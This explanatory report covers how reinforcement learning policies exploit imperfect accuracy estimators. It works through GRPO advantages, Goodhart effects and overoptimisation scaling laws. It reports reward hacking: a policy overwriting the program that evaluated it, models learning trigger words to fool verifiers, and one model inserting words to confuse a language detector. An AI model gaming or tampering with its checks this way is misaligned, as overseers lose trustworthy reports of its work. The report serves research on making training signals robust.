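# Imperfect judges as reward signals: how a policy exploits a weak accuracy estimator, and how estimators are made robust

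## What is an accuracy estimator, and how does it become a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text to improve a model at mathematics, programming or conversation. Every output needs a score, and a single run can require millions. Nobody can establish the truth about each one, so developers use a substitute, such as a program that compares answers with a key, a suite of software tests, a second neural network or a panel of paid raters. An accuracy estimator is any such substitute, used in place of the truth to score how correct or good a response is.

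Training can amplify an estimator's mistakes. If a model happens to produce wrong answers that score well, the same training that teaches it to solve problems will also teach it to produce more of those answers. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score rises while the quality the designers wanted falls.

### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, so asking it the same question sixteen times usually produces sixteen different texts. In each round of training, the policy samples several responses to a prompt, the estimator scores each one, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next round starts from the updated policy.

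*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained on mathematics, programming and logic problems by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step used 32 questions and 16 responses to each, or 512 responses. For mathematics, the policy had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a program checked it against the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. Enclosing the reasoning in the right tags earned a separate reward of equal weight. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The run involved scoring more than five million responses, which explains the appeal of an estimator that takes little compute.

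### True reward, proxy reward and two kinds of error

The true reward is the score the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the estimator's score, which training maximises. For a mathematics problem, the true reward is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, but scoring only the final answer is a design choice. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of estimator errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a designer who cares about valid reasoning should count it as an error when the estimator accepts a right answer reached through flawed steps.

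When both rewards are 0 or 1, the estimator can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wrong response that it accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Writing $r^*$ for the true reward and $\tilde r$ for the proxy, the two error rates are

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1).$$

The false positive rate is therefore a share of the wrong responses, and the false negative rate a share of the correct ones. Published figures often use other denominators, which can make a large difference. For example, an estimator might reject 10 per cent of correct responses and accept 5 per cent of wrong ones. If the policy is right 60 per cent of the time, the estimator rejects 60 correct and 380 wrong responses out of 1,000, so about 14 per cent of its rejections are mistakes. If the policy improves to 90 per cent, the same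 error rates give 90 mistaken rejections out of 185, or nearly half.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) re-examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected and found that 38.5 per cent were correct. This widely quoted figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. Calculating the false negative rate would also require a count of the correct responses that the checker accepted.

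### What each kind of estimator checks

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of an estimator's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its family. The families still differ in how they tend to err, and developers choose between them partly on that basis.

A verifier is an estimator that accepts or rejects a response. The simplest verifiers are answer-matching rules, which extract the final answer, put it into a standard form and compare it with a reference answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. They used the language model GPT-4o to judge correctness, after confirming that it agreed closely with human markers. More than 99 per cent of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers recognised only 86 per cent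 of correct answers on average, a false negative rate of 14 per cent, and only 78 per cent on a harder dataset. A rule that doesn't convert units, for example, will reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". Xu and colleagues traced most of the wrongful rejections in their sample to stray natural language in the answer or the reference answer, to formatting, and to differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

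Which answers a checker accepts depends heavily on its configuration. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a rule that wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

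Unit tests check a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. When they err, they usually accept a faulty program, because no test triggers the fault. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, the measured success rates of language models fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9 per cent. Tests can also reject correct programs. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 61.9 per cent of the extra tests that a language model wrote to catch missed faults were defective and rejected the reference solution.

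A reward model is a neural network trained on preferences or labels to give a response a numerical score. It suits tasks without an answer key, such as writing helpful advice. DeepSeek trained one for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another of its language models judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order to cancel any preference for the first position, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. Before anyone sets a threshold for acceptance, a reward model's errors are mistakes in ranking. Once there is a threshold, it can also accept wrong responses or reject correct ones. On test sets that contained deliberately corrupted wrong answers, a mathematics reward model called AceMath-7B-RM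 accepted only 2.0 per cent of the wrong responses but rejected 39.2 per cent of the correct ones, according to Gupta and Joshi.

DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning problems because it had observed that they were vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs. It used them for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

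A judge is a language model or a person who grades a response on request. A language-model judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether the two answers are equivalent, and it can handle differences in units and phrasing that a rule can't, but it tends to accept wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, and Gupta and Joshi give their error rates for MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The rule accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of the correct ones. The language-model verifier accepted 33.6 per cent of the wrong answers and still rejected 16.2 per cent of the correct ones. A common compromise is to apply the rule first and call the model only when the rule rejects an answer. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this recognised about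 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rule alone, and over 98 per cent of the answers it accepted were still correct.

Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out for itself whether a response is right, which is harder when a more skilled model wrote it. Gupta and Joshi report that one such verifier's false positive rate, the share of wrong responses it accepted, was 32 per cent for a weak model and 83 per cent for a strong one.

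Human raters usually compare two or more responses and say which is better. Their judgments are slow and costly to collect, so developers mostly use them to train a reward model, which then scores the policy's responses during its training. Raters who lack the time or expertise to check a claim judge mostly by fluency and confidence, so their more likely mistake is to accept a convincing wrong answer.

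The policy can also supply its own estimator through majority voting. It answers the same question many times, the most frequent answer becomes the reference, and every response that agrees with it is rewarded. When the majority is wrong, both errors occur together, because responses that share the mistake are rewarded and any correct response is not. Most rewards can still be correct if the wrong answers are scattered. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92 per cent of the individual rewards were, because most wrong responses also disagreed with the wrong majority and so rightly received no reward.

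### From a score to an update

The policy gradient is the calculation that turns scores into a change in the model. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive it from the aim of maximising the expected reward. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$, and a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the direction of steepest improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

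The second factor is the change in the parameters that would make response $y$ more likely. Training multiplies that change by the reward $R(y)$ and averages over the sampled responses. The estimator only supplies the multiplier, so it can be a neural network, a compiler, or a person. The formula doesn't include the reason a response scored well. Because the average covers only responses the policy produces, a flaw in the estimator doesn't affect training until a sampled response triggers it.

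A raw reward is a poor multiplier, because a score of 1 means little on a question that the policy always gets right. Most algorithms replace it with an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the policy typically does on the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap way to compute one, under the name group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, and DeepSeek later used it for R1. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives response $i$ the group-normalised advantage

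$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. In practice programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

Suppose that the group has eight responses, the size that Xu and colleagues used, and that the estimator accepts one of them. The rewards are a single 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The accepted response gets $0.875 / 0.331 \approx 2.65$, and each rejected one gets $-0.125 / 0.331 \approx -0.38$. (*DeepSeekMath* does not specify which version of the standard deviation it uses. The version that divides by seven instead of eight gives 2.47 and −0.35.) The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows how strongly the weight depends on rarity:

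| Responses accepted, out of eight | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

Dividing by the standard deviation favours questions on which the responses are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists for the method. The second row matters most for an imperfect estimator. If the one accepted response to a hard question is a false positive, it receives the largest positive weight possible in a group of eight, and the update lowers the probability of the other seven, including any correct answer among them.

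If the estimator wrongly rejects the only correct response in a group (a false negative), all eight rewards are 0, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. At one early stage of training, Xu and colleagues' rule-based checker found no correct response for 50 per cent of the prompts, while language-model annotators found none for 35 per cent. Among later algorithms, Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation from the advantage formula, and DAPO discards groups in which every response has the same reward.

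GRPO also restrains changes to the policy. It caps the gain from changing a response's probability in any one update, and it subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the starting one. In the R1-Zero run, the penalty had a small coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift but did not limit how far it could eventually move.

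Some training schemes use an improvement signal, a reward equal to the change in estimated accuracy between two points, such as a first answer and its revision. If the estimator scores the first answer 0.4 and the revision 0.7, the policy receives a reward of 0.3, even if the revision is no more accurate.

### Fooling an estimator and altering it

Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter the loop. The reference answer may be wrong, the program may extract or compare the answer badly, or the checker, test suite or judge may itself be faulty. In these three cases, the estimator returns a wrong verdict even though nobody has tampered with it. The fourth is the policy's access to the estimator. A policy that can write files or run commands may be able to change the estimator's code, delete a failing test or overwrite the stored answer. In one experiment in the survey, a small model,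 Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end of training, it was exploiting that access in 99.9 per cent of its attempts and solving 1.2 per cent of the problems.

This report covers how a policy fools an estimator without changing its code or files, influencing the verdict only through the response it submits. Preventing this requires different remedies from preventing tampering. Stricter file permissions or a sealed-off test machine can stop a policy from editing its evaluator, but they don't stop a judge from accepting a well-written wrong proof.

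## Why does training against an estimate make the estimate worse?

An estimator that is accurate when training starts can be unreliable by the end, even if nobody alters it, because its accuracy depends on which responses it scores and training changes those responses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

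In reinforcement learning, the estimate gets worse partly because choosing responses for their high scores also chooses responses whose scores are too high. It also gets worse because training changes the policy, which begins to produce responses unlike any that the developers used to fit or test the estimator.

### Selection concentrates the errors

Suppose that a verifier is 99 per cent accurate on the starting policy's responses. Its only error is to accept any response that contains a certain trigger phrase. The policy writes this phrase in 1 per cent of its responses, all of them wrong. How much harm the error does depends on how many correct responses there are to compete with it:

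| | Easier prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 20% | 0.1% |
| Wrong responses with the trigger phrase | 1% | 1% |
| Verifier's accuracy over all responses | 99% | 99% |
| Accepted responses | 21% | 1.1% |
| Wrong share of accepted responses | 4.8% | 91% |

The verifier is 99 per cent accurate on both prompts, but errors make up about 5 per cent of the accepted responses on the easier prompt (0.01/0.21) and about 91 per cent on the hard one (0.01/0.011). The accuracy figure also counts the wrong responses that the verifier rejects, whereas selection keeps only the accepted responses.

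The simplest form of training discards the rejected responses and teaches the policy to imitate the rest. If the policy imitated them perfectly, the verifier would accept every response to both prompts, but only 95 per cent of the responses to the easier prompt and 9 per cent of those to the hard one would be correct. Accuracy on the hard prompt would still have improved from 0.1 per cent.

Reinforcement learning can do worse, because it reinforces a response each time the policy samples it, which favours responses that are already common. Imagine a policy with only three options for a prompt: the correct answer, a wrong answer with the trigger phrase and a wrong answer without it. Each option has its own adjustable parameter, and the policy turns the three parameters into probabilities with the usual softmax function. Let $\pi_c$ and $\pi_t$ be the probabilities of the correct answer and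 the trigger answer, and let $J$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts. Under the average policy-gradient update,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_c} = (1 - J)(\pi_t - \pi_c).$$

Training makes the more common accepted answer more frequent relative to the other. On the easier prompt, the trigger answer peaks at 1.3 per cent of responses and falls to about 0.3 per cent by the time the verifier accepts 99 per cent. On the hard prompt, the correct answer rises from 0.1 to about 0.6 per cent, when the verifier accepts half of all responses, then declines towards zero as acceptance keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

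These exact figures won't apply to a real policy, because it shares its parameters across prompts and learns from small samples. With small samples, though, the policy is likely to produce the trigger phrase before it produces a correct answer. A group of eight responses to the hard prompt has a 7.7 per cent chance of containing the trigger phrase and a 0.8 per cent chance of containing a correct answer.

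### When noise only reduces the gain

A reward model's numerical scores are subject to the same kind of selection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy reward $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ is independent noise. If both are normally distributed, a response with proxy score $\hat x$ has an expected true reward of

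$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[\hat X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, about 0.8 of a response's above-average score is real on average. A response that scores 2 points above average is only 1.6 points better on average, and noise accounts for the other 0.4. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) classify this as the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

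Under these assumptions, a higher proxy score still means a higher expected true reward. Training raises the true reward less than it raises the proxy score, but never lowers it. The true reward can fall only if the errors behave differently, for example if they are occasionally enormous or grow as the policy changes.

Gao and colleagues think that movement of the policy explains most of the decline they observed, and they give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the data used to fit a reward model, the model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, and at those lengths, adding more text still raises the score but no longer improves quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart.

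### Low test error does not limit the loss

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a good test result doesn't guarantee a good policy. The test measures error on one distribution of responses, but optimisation then produces another, which may include many responses that were rare or absent in the data.

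Let $e(y)$ be the amount by which the estimator overrates response $y$. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\hat\pi$ the optimised one, the average overrating after training is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,e(y)\right].$$

The ratio inside the brackets is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. In the trigger example, the verifier overrates the starting policy's responses by 0.01 on average. A policy that always writes the phrase makes responses containing it 100 times as likely, so the average overrating rises to 1, which means the verifier accepts every response even though none is correct.

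A rarer flaw can do just as much harm. If the starting policy writes the phrase once in a million responses, a test on 10,000 responses will miss it 99 per cent of the time, yet a policy that always writes it still gets every answer wrong. Unless something restricts how far the policy can move, low error on the estimator's training or test data puts no useful limit on the loss after optimisation.

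The policy does have to change more to exploit a rarer flaw. Going from writing the phrase with probability $p$ to always writing it requires a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$. That is 4.6 for a phrase that appears in one of every hundred responses and 13.8 for one that appears in one of every million. Making the phrase ten thousand times rarer only triples the required divergence, which limits how much a KL penalty can protect against the flaw.

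### Why unhackable proxies are so rare

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is imperfect but can't mislead training. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this idea a formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if the set of available policies contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

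$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) > J(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always follows a fixed plan.

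The second proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the whole house on 40 per cent of days and does nothing on the rest. Its average proxy reward is 0.8 and its average true reward is 1.2. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, both averages become 1, so the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

Language models choose their responses at random, so they are in the robot's second situation. The difficulty comes from the linearity of expected reward in visit counts. A policy's visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with less weight on later occasions. Its expected reward is the sum of each action's reward multiplied by its visit count:

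$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

If a language model answers a single prompt and we treat the whole response as one action, the visit counts are the response probabilities. Policies with equal reward lie on flat, parallel surfaces in the space of visit counts, and the reward rises fastest at right angles to these surfaces. If the proxy's surfaces are tilted even slightly relative to those of the true reward, some small change in the visit counts will raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. A policy can make that change if it can adjust its probabilities in every direction.

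Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all policies, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies with a nearly maximal proxy reward doesn't remove this restriction. For a verifier on a single prompt with both correct and wrong responses, the theorem implies that one misjudged response makes the verifier hackable, unless it gives every response the same verdict. Useful unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies is finite, as with a robot that must choose from a list of fixed plans.

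Skalse and colleagues call this standard arguably too strict. A proxy fails it if any harmful move is possible, however unlikely training is to make that move. A robot that learns to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would give no credit for doing so. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training exploited deliberately flawed proxies in five of nine settings. Whether training exploits a hackable proxy depends on which direction optimisation moves the policy and how far.

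### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes with the amount of optimisation. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a gold judge, a more trusted estimator that stands in for the truth and isn't used to reward the policy. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the one with the higher gold score was labelled better. The researchers kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

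They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. For both, they measured the distance from the starting policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for a thousand samples.

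The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb roughly in proportion to $d$. With the starting score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold scores well. Both have coefficients $\alpha$, which governs the early gain, and $\beta$, which governs the later loss, and their values differ between the methods. Simple calculus gives the peaks:

| | Best-of-$n$ sampling | Reinforcement learning |
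|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance $d$ | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

The gain from best-of-$n$ sampling falls back to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

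Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ worked for every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A smaller $\beta$ makes the peak higher and further away. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to the extremal effect, so they take its decline to suggest that larger reward models remain reliable further from their training data. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

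The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it performed better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiments covered only these two sizes. KL divergences are also hard to compare across methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar change in score.

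They also used the fitted curve to estimate how much it helps to refit the reward model to the policy's new responses during training. If a run of total length $d$ is split into $k$ equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, and the coefficients stay constant, the final gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single stage. Each doubling of the number of stages therefore adds the same amount.

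The experiment leaves out errors in the labels themselves. The gold judge's preferences were the truth by definition, so the curves measure only the gap between the proxy and its labels. When people supply the labels, they can also misjudge what they want, which adds to the error.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with DPO and related methods deteriorate similarly at high KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimises less under such methods than one with 1 billion. This needn't conflict with the weak effect of policy size found in 2022, because in DPO the policy's own probabilities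 define the reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

The 2022 experiment did not produce a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Their model treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses and contains no information about any others. The best of $2M$ draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$, so even perfect use of the data can't gain much more than that. A KL divergence of $K$ also limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which matches the early growth in the 2022 curves. Once $K$ exceeds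 about $\log M$, the data contain no more information to guide the policy, and moving it further risks overoptimisation.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt{M}$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Over that 500-fold increase in data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40 per cent. A second method, reweighting sampled responses, gave similar results, but the researchers did not train a policy against the proxies.

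Newer experiments also weaken the case for choosing an estimator by its test score. Gao and colleagues had suspected that two reward models with equal error on held-out data would be equally robust to optimisation, and found weak evidence for it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared language-model judges of creative writing that gave only a verdict with judges that wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when used to train policies, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The difference was statistically clear in five.

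A version of one reasoning judge saved partway through its training, with 79.2 per cent accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent. Judge size had a more consistent effect than accuracy. Larger verdict-only judges continued to help even when they had more parameters than the policy they were training.

These results depend heavily on the gold judge, which was a verdict-only model from the same family as the judges under test. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning may not explain the difference in results. When Raychev and colleagues asked another language model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy with the verdict-only judge 42 times, close to an even split. In one setting, a policy with a verdict-only judge began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line when its gold rating peaked,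 which readers might well mark down.

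## Which estimator errors do damage?

Nearly every estimator has a flaw that training could exploit, yet many runs with flawed estimators succeed. Success depends less on the error rate than on whether the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else in the question or response, such as a keyword or a style of notation. The rates of random errors stay the same during training, but the rates of systematic errors can change a great deal because the policy can learn to write the keyword or avoid the notation.

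### Random errors weaken the signal

Let $a$ be the false positive rate and $b$ the false negative rate. If errors are random, a wrong response scores $a$ on average and a correct one scores $1-b$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = a + (1 - a - b)\,r^*.$$

The constant $a$ raises every response's expected score equally, so subtracting the group mean removes it. The true reward remains, multiplied by $J = 1 - a - b$. $J$ is Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a diagnostic test separates positive cases from negative ones. (Earlier formulas also use $J$ for expected reward, which is unrelated.) A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1, and a coin flip has a $J$ of 0. If $J$ is negative, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong response than a correct one.

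GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does when the policy gives a wrong response with probability $p$. The verifier then accepts a share $q = (1-b) - Jp$ of all responses, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, and the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$. With learning rate $\eta$, the probability of a wrong response changes as

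$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

If $J$ is positive, wrong responses eventually disappear. If it is zero, the share of wrong responses doesn't change systematically, and if it is negative, wrong responses eventually replace correct ones. Noise that leaves $J$ positive therefore slows learning but doesn't change the final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. A policy that never produces a correct response can't learn even from a perfect verifier.

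False positives and false negatives have the same effect on $J$ but different effects on $\sigma$. The formula gives these gaps between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses:

| Policy's correct responses | No errors | 30% false negatives ($J = 0.7$) | 30% false positives ($J = 0.7$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 1.5 | 8.4 |

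On a hard question, a correct response normally stands out because the verifier rejects nearly everything else. Frequent false positives remove that contrast, while false negatives mostly preserve it. On an easy question, frequent false negatives remove the contrast and false positives mostly preserve it.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while flipping some of the verdicts. Accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy with a $J$ of 0.3 reached 16.0 per cent when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 per cent when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 per cent without noise. The policy was wrong on most problems, and the formula predicts that false positives do more damage in that case. The noisy runs ended below the clean one because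 all runs had the same limited training time.

### Where tolerance of random noise ends

Some policies still learn under much heavier noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, giving an average $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent under clean rewards. In a programming experiment, Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts for up to 15 per cent of groups, and the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run's.

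Other runs went badly even though $J$ was positive. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the rewards, although a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping 10 per cent of verdicts on individual responses, instead of on whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In a third set of experiments, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

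The runs in that third set had a fixed budget and a KL penalty but no clipping, which normally caps each update in GRPO. Restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy by about 6 points. The KL penalty may make some of the accuracy loss permanent, because in Rad and colleagues' analysis it stops the policy at a mixture of correct and wrong responses that depends on $J$. Noise can also erode abilities that the training doesn't target. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 per cent after training on noisy rewards. Some algorithms rescale the gradient to compensate for known error rates, but they assume the errors are random.

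### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The $J$ analysis fails when the verifier is more likely to accept some wrong responses than others. On the earlier hard prompt, the verifier wrongly accepts the 1 per cent of responses that contain a trigger phrase. At the start, $a$ is about 0.01, $b$ is 0 and $J$ is about 0.99, which predicts almost perfect learning. But responses with the trigger phrase displace the correct answer during training. By the end, almost every wrong response contains the phrase, so $a$ is close to 1 and $J$ is close to 0.

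Egashira and colleagues studied this process on an arithmetic task for which they had an exact verifier. Each problem was a sum of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one flaw at a time to the verifier and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new problems and four responses to each. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of correct answers when a model has one attempt, measured on 500 further problems:

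| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use displayed equations | 85.2 | 93.0 |
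| Rejects correct answers without displayed equations | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a certain format, the policy first abandoned the format and then learned arithmetic. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, although its false negative rate was close to 100 per cent at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. If the verifier rejects every answer to a whole category of questions, the policy learns nothing from them, because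 it can't avoid rejection by changing how it answers.

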